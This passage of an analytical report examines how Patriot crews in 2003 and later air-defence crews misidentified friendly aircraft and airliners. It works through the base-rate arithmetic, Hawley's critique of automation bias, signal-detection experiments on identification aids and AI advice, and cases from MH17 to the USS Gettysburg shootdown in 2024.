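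The 4,000-to-1 ratio explains how a system can be right almost all the time while a large share of its engagements still hit friends. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft, an error rate of about 0.005 percent per sortie. But American batteries carried out 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against aircraft, so 18 percent of them hit friends. A pilot about to fly past a battery would want the first figure, while the second is closer to what a crew needs to know when a missile symbol appears on the screen.

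The share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If the system makes *e* false engagements per sortie, friendly aircraft fly *N* sorties, and the batteries engage all *M* missiles the enemy fires, that share is *eN* / (*eN* + *M*). With 41,000 sorties and the same error rate, *eN* stays at 2 and only *M* changes.

| Real missiles | All engagements | Share that hit friends |
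|---|---|---|
| 200 | 202 | 1% |
| 90 | 92 | 2% |
| 9 (Iraq, 2003) | 11 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 100% |

The equipment is equally accurate in every row. The bottom row also describes the rest of the 2003 campaign, because the Patriots had no more ballistic missiles to shoot at after the F/A-18 was lost, so any further engagement would have been an error. With only nine missiles, reducing the share of engagements that were errors to 1 percent would have required an error rate of about one in 450,000 sorties, 22 times better than the batteries achieved.

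This arithmetic counts each sortie once, which is a simplification. With about 60 batteries in the field, the Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. If every battery had observed every sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, with one error in about 1.2 million. But many aircraft never came near a battery, so the risk to those that did was higher than one in 20,500. Two events are also a very small sample. If errors happen independently at a constant rate, two of them are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 6,000 and one in 170,000. If the second launch was at a phantom target caused by radar interference, as Hawley believes, sorties are the wrong denominator, because interference depends largely on how many radars operate close together.

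A crew with an 18 percent chance of hitting a friend may still be right to fire, because there is an 82 percent chance that the target is a missile, perhaps with a chemical warhead. Suppose that letting a missile through kills, on average, a quarter as many people as shooting down a friendly aircraft. The expected loss from holding fire is then 0.82 × 0.25, or about 0.21 of an aircrew, against 0.18 from firing, so firing is still slightly better. But an 18 percent chance of a mistake does justify using every available second to check the target.

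Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, was blunter during the war. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*) that a system unable to tell aircraft from missiles needed much more restrictive rules of engagement, because no Iraqi aircraft were flying and almost any aircraft in the sky was American or British. He was right about who was flying, but knowing this would have protected the two aircraft only if the screens had shown them as aircraft. A rule strict enough to protect aircraft that appear as missiles also has to restrict firing at real missiles.

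### How the Army got there

Vane wanted an explanation of how his branch had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable, rather than another analysis of the two nights. The laboratory's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the secret inquiry files, interviewing people at Fort Bliss and watching crews train. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley traced the shootdowns to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years before the war.

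Patriot's designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, paying little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could perform them. Operational tests showed that the system sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully correct this in later software, and preferred to look for technical solutions such as more artificial intelligence. The people who wrote the crews' training and procedures learned little about the problem. Everyone assumed that operators would make up for the errors, but no test had checked whether they could.

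Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War made matters worse by encouraging the Army to teach crews to trust the system without question. Crews continued to believe that it would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. They practised air battles as a routine, much as they practised setting up the equipment, and the Army judged them by how well they performed the routine. The Army's board of inquiry called this "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with so little training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the control stations and battalion command centres. The result was what psychologists call automation bias, relying on a machine's output more than its reliability justifies.

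Hawley included his own profession in the criticism. During a later test, an Army manager asked him how specialists in human performance could have worked on Patriot for 20 years and missed all this. He went back through their assessments and found that they had concentrated on controls, symbols and questionnaires, as if the operators still ran the weapon by hand rather than supervising a machine that ran itself. Some of the problems had shown up in test results, but officials had put them down to isolated gaps in training that could be fixed later, and most were never fixed. The assessments never mentioned the *Vincennes*, although specialists had discussed that case widely.

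Hawley says he warned the Army of all this in 1992, in a paper on automation in air defence, but could not get developers to act on it. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. The 1992 version was never published, so the evidence for these predictions is his own account. He thinks his field is good at predicting what kinds of errors people will make with a system but very weak at predicting when those errors will happen, or how many.

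### The reprimand

The Army's board agreed with much of this diagnosis but still wanted to reprimand the tactical director in the F/A-18 case, because it held that he had enough evidence after the launch to end the engagement. Hawley objected that this judgment relied on hindsight. He also argued that the crews had done what the Army taught them, with their commanders' encouragement and under a common but mistaken belief that the system was reliable.

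The board's view has some merit. Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and the table of flight data was available. If the director had meant only to ready the launchers, as Hawley says, the launch was a clear sign to him that something had gone wrong.

It did not show that the target was friendly, though. Two batteries had reported a missile, intelligence officers had warned of chemical warheads, and aborting would have risked letting one land on American troops. He had seconds to decide. The board's evidence is secret, and it may include something on the screens that he should have noticed. On the public evidence, Hawley has the better argument, because the board expected this officer to show the kind of judgement that it accused the Army of failing to teach.

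### The dangerous middle ground

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley was less hopeful than before that people could reliably supervise such systems at all. Borrowing a phrase from the design writer Donald Norman, he placed Patriot in the "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and full, dependable automation. An operator must still step in at critical moments because the system's rules handle ambiguous cases badly, but is badly placed to do so because the system does everything else.

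He gives several reasons. People cannot stay alert for hours while nothing unusual happens, and a long run of correct results makes them stop checking. An operator who has not been actively involved in an engagement is slower to notice that it has gone wrong and needs time to understand the situation. Skills fade when the machine does the work. Simulators could help, but the extreme situations in which a person has to intervene are the hardest to reproduce. It seems to follow that a partial improvement in the software can make supervision harder, because failures become rarer and the operator gets less practice in handling them.

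Hawley's best-known claim is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. A crew can stop a wrong engagement only if they can tell when the system has misclassified a target. Otherwise they will approve whatever it recommends, and the weapon will do what it would have done without them. American policy requires "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley complains that nobody has clearly defined the term and that developers think they meet the requirement by putting "a warm body" at the console.

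The Tornado case supports the claim well. Two soldiers checked the track and fired, and a battery in automatic mode would probably have done the same. The battery south of Karbala offers weaker support. Its crew belonged to the same force and presumably had much the same training, but they had more time, and they held fire while they examined the second Hornet's flight data. If the anonymous accounts of that night are accurate, even a poorly trained crew can add something when it has enough time.

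The argument is also hard to reconcile with the Defense Science Board's call for more operator control, because asking people to supervise more is a weak safeguard if they supervise poorly. Hawley admits that he is no longer sure what an "adequately trained" supervisor would be, and says it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He proposes changing the job so that operators can influence the system at more points in an engagement. He also wants crews to assume at the start that the system makes mistakes, and to use hard cases to learn when they can rely on it. Air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers show that organisations can sustain this kind of wariness, but he thought the Army's Patriot units still did not.

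### Why nobody proposed removing the automatic mode

Hawley does not oppose highly automated air defence. In a saturation attack, when an enemy fires many ballistic missiles at once, operators who have to approve each engagement can't keep up. According to the MIT lecture slides on Patriot, an officer has 10 to 60 seconds to verify one track. At that rate, checking ten missiles arriving together would take between 100 seconds and ten minutes, and the longer figure exceeds the whole flight time of many short-range missiles. Operators can also trust a system too little and hold its fire when it should shoot, and people on the ground can die as a result.

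The base rate supports the same conclusion. In the table above, only 1 percent of engagements hit friends in an attack with 200 missiles, so checking each one would take time the crew does not have and find very few errors. When missiles are rare and friendly aircraft are common, checks would find more errors, and the crew usually has more time to make them. Automatic fire therefore makes most sense against a mass nuclear attack at the edge of space, the kind of war that Patriot's automatic mode came from, and least sense over Iraq.

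Choosing one mode for a whole war works only if the war is clearly of one type. The Defense Science Board expected later conflicts to be harder than the 2003 invasion, with Patriot defending against missiles and aircraft at the same time. Crews would then need to switch quickly between trusting the system and questioning it, which an all-or-nothing mode makes difficult.

### What the Army and Air Force changed

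The quickest change came after the F/A-18 was lost, when the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to engage, even in self-defence. A battery could fire only when an Air Force controller specifically authorised the shot. Had the rule applied earlier, it might have saved the Tornado, because a controller was more likely to know which aircraft were coming in to land. But Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a request, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of combat. Iraq fired nothing more that Patriot had to stop, so the rule was never tested against a missile attack. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

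The Army also changed the controls. Some units had continued to put their launchers on standby to prevent automatic launches, the practice that went wrong on the night White died. According to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), this practice had been replaced by a new function called Weapon Safe, which stops the system from engaging a track until an operator explicitly consents. If the tactical director ordered the crew only to ready the launchers that night, Weapon Safe would probably have prevented the launch. It would not have prevented the Tornado shootdown, because that crew did consent to the engagement.

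A third change put more people into the decision. In 2006 the Army tested a Fire Coordination Center inside the battalion command post, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, because its officers had concluded that two soldiers in a van could no longer run an engagement alone. Hawley puts the time for a decision in the Tornado case at less than 10 seconds, and a larger team would have had trouble contributing anything in that time. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the crew had about a minute. By 2017 Hawley reported that the Army had added oversight to the chain of decisions, and that its training included incidents like those of 2003 and taught soldiers to query the system to confirm or disprove its classifications. He thought the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system is sometimes wrong.

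The reforms did not include changes that would have taken more of soldiers' time. The laboratory and the Air Defense School built a demonstration course in which experienced operators coached a unit through deliberately difficult problems, and it went well. Units could afterwards acquire the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to reorganise its teaching around the method, which the team thought mattered most. Courses did not get substantially longer. The personnel system also kept moving soldiers on, although research reported in Armed Forces Journal suggests that reaching even an ordinary professional standard takes several years of full-time work.

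### What later tests found

The 2006 test was the first real check on these reforms, and the test crews finished their training events without reaching the performance goals. Hawley reports that simulated friendly fire was "still all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that had led to friendly fire in Iraq, such as dropped or wrongly matched tracks and lost connections. His team came under great pressure to support the new software anyway, and the request to release it mostly ignored the human problems. He partly blames the rules. The programme manager has to plan a fix for any faulty equipment a test exposes, and an independent evaluator follows the plan's progress. If the problem is poor training, the evaluator can only inform the training commands, which do not have to respond.

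The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which checks how weapons perform in the hands of ordinary troops, reported on the same test in *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)* (2007). It found that Patriot worked much better with other air defence systems than in 2002, which suggests progress on sharing information. Its findings on operators hardly changed over the next decade, in *Patriot/MEADS* (2010), *Patriot* (2015) and *PAC-3* (2017).

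| Software release | Test | Published finding about operators |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2006–07 | More work for some operators, and some tasks needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided |
| 6.5 | 2009–10 | The system's complexity had outgrown the operators' capabilities and training |
| 7 | Reported in 2013 | Training inadequate for complex engagements |
| 8 | 2016–17 | Training still inadequate for complex engagements |

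Release 8 was supposed to improve combat identification, make better use of Mode 5 and reduce false tracks, so it was aimed at the faults of 2003. The public can't tell whether it succeeded, because DOT&E keeps the details of Patriot's shortfalls secret.

Two of DOT&E's open recommendations bear directly on the shootdowns. In 2005 it asked the Army to test Patriot in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, the conditions in which the system had failed. In 2017 DOT&E was still asking for this and for a flight test against an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon the Tornado had appeared to be.

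An error this rare is hard to measure even in a large exercise. To be 95 percent confident that a system makes fewer than one error in 20,500 sorties, testers would have to observe about 61,500 sorties without an error, 50 percent more than the coalition flew during the invasion. Yet friendly fire occurred repeatedly in the 2006 test, which was far smaller. Some of that is to be expected because testers set out to strain crews, but it also suggests that the danger to an aircraft near a battery in confusing conditions is well above the wartime average.

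Later reviews give little sign that the operator problem has gone away. In its final assessment of release 8, DOT&E's *PAC-3* (2018) described the training weaknesses as long-standing and reported new problems in how operators and equipment worked together. According to DOT&E's *PAC-3* (2020), the pandemic pushed the next user test back to 2022. Soldiers began testing an upgrade that June. One sergeant quoted in MilitarySpot's *Air defenders test newest Patriot missile upgrades* found the new interface much easier to learn, because operators needed only key words instead of memorising a whole database. That should shorten basic instruction, but it gives little indication of whether a crew will recognise a false track.

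The Defense Science Board had expected Patriot to turn into a new, better-connected system by about 2015. The Army built a command network that connects Patriot's radars and launchers with other radars, so a crew no longer depends on one battery's view of the sky. The network finished its main operational test in October 2022, but the results on effectiveness, usability and training are in a secret report, according to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* (2023). The Army section of DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has chapters on the network and a new radar, but none on Patriot itself.

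## Experiments on how people use identification aids, 2000 to 2026

Patriot's test reports are secret, so outsiders can learn little from them about why crews accept or reject what a screen shows. Psychologists have studied the question more openly, by giving volunteers a computer task and an aid that helps to mark targets. They control how often the aid is wrong and count the errors. The volunteers have looked for armed figures in a video game, camouflaged soldiers on slides, and enemy aircraft in partly hidden pictures.

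### Telling friend from foe and deciding to fire

Two shooters may make different mistakes because one is worse at telling friend from foe, or because one is readier to fire. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, separates these two causes. It assumes that the shooter has some amount of evidence that each target is hostile, and fires when that evidence passes a threshold. Enemies produce more evidence on average, but the amounts overlap, because a friend in dust can look more threatening than an enemy in the open.

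Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person tells the two groups apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of enemies the person fires on, and F is the share of friends the person fires on. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. A d′ of zero means the person is guessing.

A shooter who fires on 90 percent of enemies and 10 percent of friends is about as good at telling friend from foe as one who fires on 97 percent of enemies and 25 percent of friends. Both have a d′ of about 2.56, but the second has a lower threshold for firing. Orders to be careful would make the second shooter fire on fewer friends, but also on fewer enemies. A better sight, or an aid that adds information, could improve both rates.

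The best threshold depends on the share of targets that are hostile and on how bad each error is. Firing is the better choice when the evidence is likelier to come from an enemy than from a friend by more than this factor:

β = (share of friends ÷ share of enemies) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of sparing an enemy)

If friends outnumber enemies by three to one and shooting a friend is twice as bad as sparing an enemy, β is 6, and the shooter should hold fire unless the evidence is more than six times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. If the evidence from friends and from enemies follows bell curves of equal width, this threshold lies d′/2 + ln(β)/d′ standard deviations above the average for friends.

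### How far "unknown" should move the threshold

A friend-or-foe set on a rifle marks a target as a friend if the target's transponder answers, and otherwise as "unknown". An "unknown" result should make the shooter more ready to fire, and how much more depends on how many friends' transponders fail.

A shooter with a d′ of 2 faces as many enemies as friends and thinks shooting a friend is four times as bad as sparing an enemy. Without an aid, the shooter's optimal β is 4. If 90 percent of friends answer the aid, it labels ten enemies "unknown" for every friend it labels "unknown", so the optimal β falls to 4 × 0.1, or 0.4.

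| Situation | β | Best threshold | Enemies fired on | "Unknown" friends fired on | All friends fired on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid, half of targets hostile | 4 | 1.69 | 62% | no aid | 4.5% |
| "Unknown", half of friends answer | 2 | 1.35 | 74% | 9% | 4.5% |
| "Unknown", 90% of friends answer | 0.4 | 0.54 | 93% | 29% | 2.9% |
| "Unknown", 90% of friends answer, 5% of targets hostile | 7.6 | 2.01 | 49% | 2% | 0.2% |

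If half of friends answer the aid, it does not make friends any safer here, even though the shooter uses it perfectly. The shooter hits more enemies, because an "unknown" result justifies firing on weaker evidence. The better aid makes friends safer as a group, but a friend whose set has failed is in much more danger than if nobody had an aid. When only one target in twenty is hostile, the shooter still needs strong visual evidence before firing on an "unknown" target.

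The table is based on the assumption that a set's failure is unrelated to how its owner looks. If smoke both blocks the signal and hides the uniform, an "unknown" result is a weaker reason to lower the threshold.

### Rifle lights and delayed maps

In an experiment published in 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested whether people make this kind of adjustment. Twenty-four volunteers did a simulated identification task with and without a rifle-mounted aid that could mark a target as "unknown". The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told half the volunteers how reliable it was. They measured reliance by how much each person's threshold changed between conditions.

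The volunteers who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their thresholds more appropriately than those who had to work it out. People who trusted the aid's signals relied on them more, but their estimates of its reliability did not correlate with how much they relied on it. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, his summary of a Canadian defence research project, reports a similar finding from the University of Toronto group that worked on such aids. Users' trust guided how they used the system, even though it was not always well matched to it.

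Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, compared a rifle aid with a map of friendly positions. Their 24 volunteers, mostly defence laboratory staff and students, played a soldier at a checkpoint in a modified video game. Figures crossed the scene one at a time, and the volunteers had to tell friends from enemies by their weapons, uniforms and walk, and by whether they were aiming. Both aids worked perfectly. In one condition, a light on the rifle turned blue when it was aimed at a friend. In another, the volunteers could call up a map with a blue dot for each friendly soldier.

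With either aid, the volunteers shot more enemies and fewer friends than without one, and d′ rose. The two aids helped about equally, but the volunteers were readier to fire when they had the map, as if they assumed that a figure without a dot was probably an enemy. That assumption was sound here because every friend had an accurate dot.

Bryant and Smith then made the dots lag by ten seconds, again with 24 volunteers. The volunteers still shot more than 90 percent of the enemies, but shot many more friends. A soldier walking at 1.4 metres a second is 14 metres from a dot that is ten seconds old, far enough to look unmarked. Telling the volunteers about the delay made no difference. When the dots became current again, errors fell to their earlier level, so the volunteers had not simply become tired or careless.

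Bryant and Smith attribute the errors to a lower threshold, because sensitivity (d′) did not change significantly. This is doubtful, because a person who shoots the same share of enemies and more friends has a lower d′ by definition, and an experiment with two dozen people could easily miss a moderate drop. A late map also contains less information than a current one, so some loss of sensitivity is to be expected.

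### Why a warning may not help

Telling people about the aid's weakness helped in Wang's experiment but not in Bryant and Smith's. The order of the sessions may partly explain the difference. In Bryant and Smith's experiment, every volunteer experienced the delay unannounced before experiencing it announced. Some may have noticed it without being told, which would make the two conditions more alike.

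The warnings also differed in how easy they were to use. With a reliability figure, a person knows roughly how much weight to give the word "unknown". A warning that the map is ten seconds old is useful only to someone who can estimate where each dot should be by now, while an armed person walks past. A better display could do that work for the user. In one of the experiments that Bryant summarises, volunteers told friend from foe better when the Toronto group showed the aid's reliability through a graphic that visibly degraded. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when this information was in the aid's own display rather than beside it.

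The evidence for giving people feedback about their own trust is weaker. In an Australian experiment on automated advice in general, *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), such feedback did not help people use the advice more accurately or add to the benefit of showing them more about the automation.

Explaining why an aid makes mistakes can lead people to rely on it when they shouldn't. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked for a camouflaged soldier on slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army base. The task tested only detection, since the students did not have to decide which side the soldier was on. An automated aid gave its own answer for each slide. The students trusted it at first, but once they had seen it make mistakes, they distrusted even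 a reliable aid. If the researchers explained why the aid might err, the students trusted it again and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

Explaining why an aid fails can make its failures seem excusable without telling the user how common they are. The failure rate explains less but is more useful for setting a threshold.

Dzindolet and some of the same colleagues had found the opposite tendency two years earlier. In that experiment, 91 students judged 200 slides without an aid or with one that was right about 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time. At all three accuracy levels, students relied on the aid too much more often than too little. The 2003 studies suggest that the reverse can happen after people have seen an aid fail.

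### Nine thousand people and an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a survey instead of a video game and had a much larger sample, about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In the survey, conducted in 2022, each person learned to tell friendly aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail, practised five times with feedback, and then identified ten aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft, with part of it hidden.

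After most answers, a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, recommended an identification, and the person could change their answer or keep it. The researchers described the team member either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still in testing, and chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

People switched their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for people in the middle, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. People who did better during practice also switched less. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points, whether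 the adviser was an AI or a person.

The survey shows who relies on AI more, but it is weak evidence of who relies on it too much. Participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 out of five practice aircraft, and tossing a coin would have averaged 2.5. Someone who can barely do the task should switch answers if a well-tested system disagrees. The advice was wrong about half the time, which made it worthless, but nobody had told the participants this. Without a stated reliability, there is no best threshold for switching to compare participants with, and a high rate of switching may be good judgement.

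### West Point cadets

For *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
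| Switched when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the matched public to follow wrong advice from the AI. They also considered how well tested the adviser was, which the public ignored, and treated AI and human advisers almost the same. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets learned this from military education and training with AI, but say their data cannot prove it.

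Other explanations are possible. The cadets were much better at the task, although the finding held after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. They also took the test three years after the public did, and in between ChatGPT appeared and many more people learned that a confident AI can be wrong. The researchers argue that the average person's knowledge had not changed enough to matter, but they did not test a new public sample in 2025.

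The study also seems to show strong under-reliance on AI advice, known as algorithm aversion, but its measure of this is doubtful. In about 45 percent of the easier rounds with AI advice, both groups failed to follow correct advice, far more often than they followed wrong advice. However, the researchers counted cadets as following the advice only if they switched to it. The analysis appears to include rounds in which the cadet had already chosen the recommended answer and had no reason to switch. It covers 516 rounds, close to the 524 or so expected in total from 236 cadets with five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions. If so, much of the apparent aversion is agreement with the AI.

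The *Vincennes* case, which Kahn and colleagues also cite, does not show algorithm aversion. They say the crew rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of an airliner, but Aegis had measured the airliner's flight without identifying it. Dzindolet's work gives stronger evidence of under-reliance, because students in it came to distrust reliable aids after seeing them err.

### Volunteers at screens and crews at war

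The main objection to all these experiments is that the volunteers were not in danger, tired or under orders, and their mistakes killed no one. In pilot trials for Bryant and Smith, people were so anxious not to shoot friends that they held fire too often. The researchers therefore told later volunteers that any enemy who got past would help attack an orphanage. The instructions determined how readily volunteers fired, and a different story would probably have changed the number of friends they shot.

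Danger should lower the threshold for firing considerably. In the example above, the shooter thought killing a friend was four times as bad as sparing an enemy. If the enemy may kill him, he might weigh the two errors equally. For an "unknown" target, with 90 percent of friends answering, β then falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and he fires on 56 percent of the friends whose sets have failed, up from 29 percent, though his eyesight and his aid are the same. So the rates of friendly fire in these experiments are a poor guide to rates in battle, but comparisons between two aids under the same instructions are more likely to hold.

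The air defence crews who became more inclined to call an aircraft hostile after a mock attack fit this pattern. In *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification*, Greitzer and Andrews (2008) list stress and sleep loss among the main contributors to past friendly fire. They argue that training has to counter soldiers' false expectations as well as teach them to recognise targets.

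In Horowitz and Kahn's later study, cadets did the task differently from the general public. This undermines their earlier defence of using the general public, which was that there was no reason to expect military personnel to differ. The difference does not show that professionals are always safer. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an ethics paper, cites one study in which less experienced radiologists seemed more likely to follow an AI's reading of a mammogram, and another in which experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss a problem that the automation had not flagged. The aircraft surveys could not detect missed problems of this kind, because people could change an answer only after receiving advice.

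Researchers have found it easier to study professionals under heavy workload than in danger. In 2026 USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, reported that Army aviators complied more with automation when their mental workload was higher. Their stated trust in the automation was not enough to predict how they used it. The aviators did flying tasks, such as tracking and managing resources, so the result applies to identification only by analogy. It agrees with the Canadian finding that people's beliefs about an aid are a poor guide to how much they rely on it, but not with the finding that their trust predicts their reliance. The aviators' workload may explain the difference, or the two teams may have measured different kinds of trust.

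The aids in the laboratory also erred far more often than a fielded system does. Lyell and Coiera, in a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more over-reliance errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Experiments in which the adviser is wrong half the time, or even one time in ten, may therefore understate the trust that crews develop in a system like Patriot, which was almost always right. A 12-minute survey also cannot reproduce an uneventful shift.

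Bryant's project planned to test its findings in a military field exercise and considered one at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in July 2008. The exercise offered no direct way to measure the decisions he wanted to study. The forward air controllers, who make many of the key identifications, were helping to run it and so produced no data. Bryant found that organisers were reluctant to change exercises they had designed for training, and he dropped the field test.

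## Misidentified aircraft in recent wars, 2014 to December 2026

Bryant could not find a training exercise in which to observe identification decisions, but crews have made real ones in recent wars. Since 2014 air defence crews have hit at least three airliners, over Ukraine, near Tehran, and near Grozny in southern Russia, the last during a drone alert in December 2024. American and allied forces have brought down five American fighters, counting one lost in December 2026 whose investigation has only begun. In the same period hostile drones twice got through to American bases and killed soldiers. Governments have published detailed findings on a few of these cases and very little on the others.

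### Two airliners, MH17 and PS752

On 17 July 2014 a Soviet-designed Buk anti-aircraft missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (MH17) over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 298 people aboard died. An international criminal investigation traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in absentia of murder, although it accepted that they had probably meant to shoot down a Ukrainian military aircraft.

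A complete Buk battery has a search radar and a command vehicle, which give its launchers information about aircraft over a wide area. This launcher apparently worked alone, with only the radar on its chassis. That radar could show the crew the contact's distance, direction, height and speed, but not its nationality or type. A military IFF challenge would not have helped either, because an airliner does not answer one.

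MH17 was flying at 33,000 feet and about 900 kilometres an hour, too high and too fast for the propeller-driven An-26 transport that separatists claimed to have shot down three days earlier. An Il-76, a large jet transport that Ukraine also flew, could have matched that height and speed. The best clue to the aircraft's identity was the amount of airliner traffic. Ukraine had closed the airspace only up to 32,000 feet, and the Dutch Safety Board counted 160 airliners that crossed the area above that height on the day of the crash. A lone contact at cruising height was much more likely to be an airliner than a military transport, and a crew with an internet connection could have looked it up on a public flight-tracking site.

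On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq, a short-range Tor battery of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 (PS752) with two missiles soon after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran's accident investigators reported in 2021 that the crew had moved the battery and failed to realign it with north, so its radar showed bearings that were wrong by more than 100 degrees.

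Such a battery measures a target's direction relative to its own chassis, then adds the direction the chassis is pointing. If the chassis direction is wrong, every aircraft on the screen appears rotated around the battery by the same angle. The airliner was climbing away to the north-west, but the screen showed it to the south-west, flying towards Tehran as an incoming cruise missile might.

The misalignment did not affect distance, height or speed. The screen still showed an object climbing steadily, which would be odd for a cruise missile nearing its target. The crew could also have noticed that the airport's traffic seemed to be rising from a place with no runway. According to the Iranian report, the operator's message to his coordination centre did not get through, so he fired without the permission his orders required. A Canadian government team found no evidence that anyone had planned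 the shootdown, and blamed the recklessness and incompetence of the Iranian authorities.

### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The *Gettysburg* belongs to the same class as the *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air 655, but uses a much later version of Aegis. The group was fighting the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen and had been firing drones and missiles at ships in the Red Sea for more than a year. The account below relies on reports by Air Force Times and the military news site TWZ about the Navy's investigation, which was released with many redactions in December 2025.

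| Greenwich time, 21 December | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The carrier's aircraft take off to attack Houthi targets in Yemen |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16, the radio network on which the ships and aircraft share their positions and tracks, is down |
| Later that evening | The Houthis fire back sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders reassign some of the attacking jets to defend the ships |
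| 11:25 p.m. | The *Gettysburg* fires a missile at a Super Hornet that is about to land on the carrier |
| 11:26 p.m. | It fires another at a second Super Hornet |

On 22 December local time, the cruiser in the Red Sea fired on the first jet, a tanker that had just refuelled the second. The tanker's two crew members watched the missile rise and assumed it was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them they ejected, and it hit the empty aircraft. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and then another missile coming. They considered ejecting, but the pilot lit the afterburners and decided to wait a moment longer. The missile's motor burned out, it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, and they landed safely on the carrier. The cruiser had also selected a third Super Hornet as a target but did not fire on it.

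### Two safeguards with faults that the crew did not know about

The *Gettysburg*'s IFF and Link 16 had both been failing for weeks. Over Link 16, friendly aircraft report their position and identity without being queried, as vehicles do in blue force tracking.

Link 16 had been dropping out regularly, and its performance had become noticeably worse. The IFF faults were intermittent. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list, which includes out-of-date replies on the display, missing Mode 5 replies, and replies that the system did not match to the tracks the ships build from their pooled radar data. An intermittent fault can mislead a crew more than an obvious total failure, because a display that shows some friendly aircraft gives the crew reason to believe that it shows them all.

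The sailors on duty in the combat information centre did not know that IFF was not working. Reports of its faults had not properly reached the higher levels of command, and the strike group had left the faults largely unrepaired. Investigators wrote that "expectation and false belief" about the two systems contributed to the shootdown.

A missing IFF reply is stronger evidence that a contact is hostile when the system reliably shows the replies of friendly aircraft. Suppose a contact is equally likely to be any of three objects, two returning friendly jets and one cruise missile, and no IFF reply appears beside it.

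| Share of friends whose replies reach the screen | Chance that a silent contact is the missile |
|---|---|
| 98% | 96% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% |
| None | 33% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much depended on the state of the ship's own equipment. A crew that thinks the top row applies will take the missing reply as strong evidence of a missile. If the bottom row actually applies, the missing reply does not change the odds, and the contact is twice as likely to be a friend as a missile.

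Observers on the *Gettysburg* also wrongly concluded that all the friendly aircraft had landed, after some radio messages went unacknowledged as the jets came back from their missions. Anyone who believes that will take any contact for an enemy, whatever IFF shows. The system labelled the two Super Hornets "unknown" instead of friendly, and the crew then took them for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. Like such a missile, an aircraft landing on a carrier descends towards a ship, although it normally flies much more slowly. The Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 was also coming in to land.

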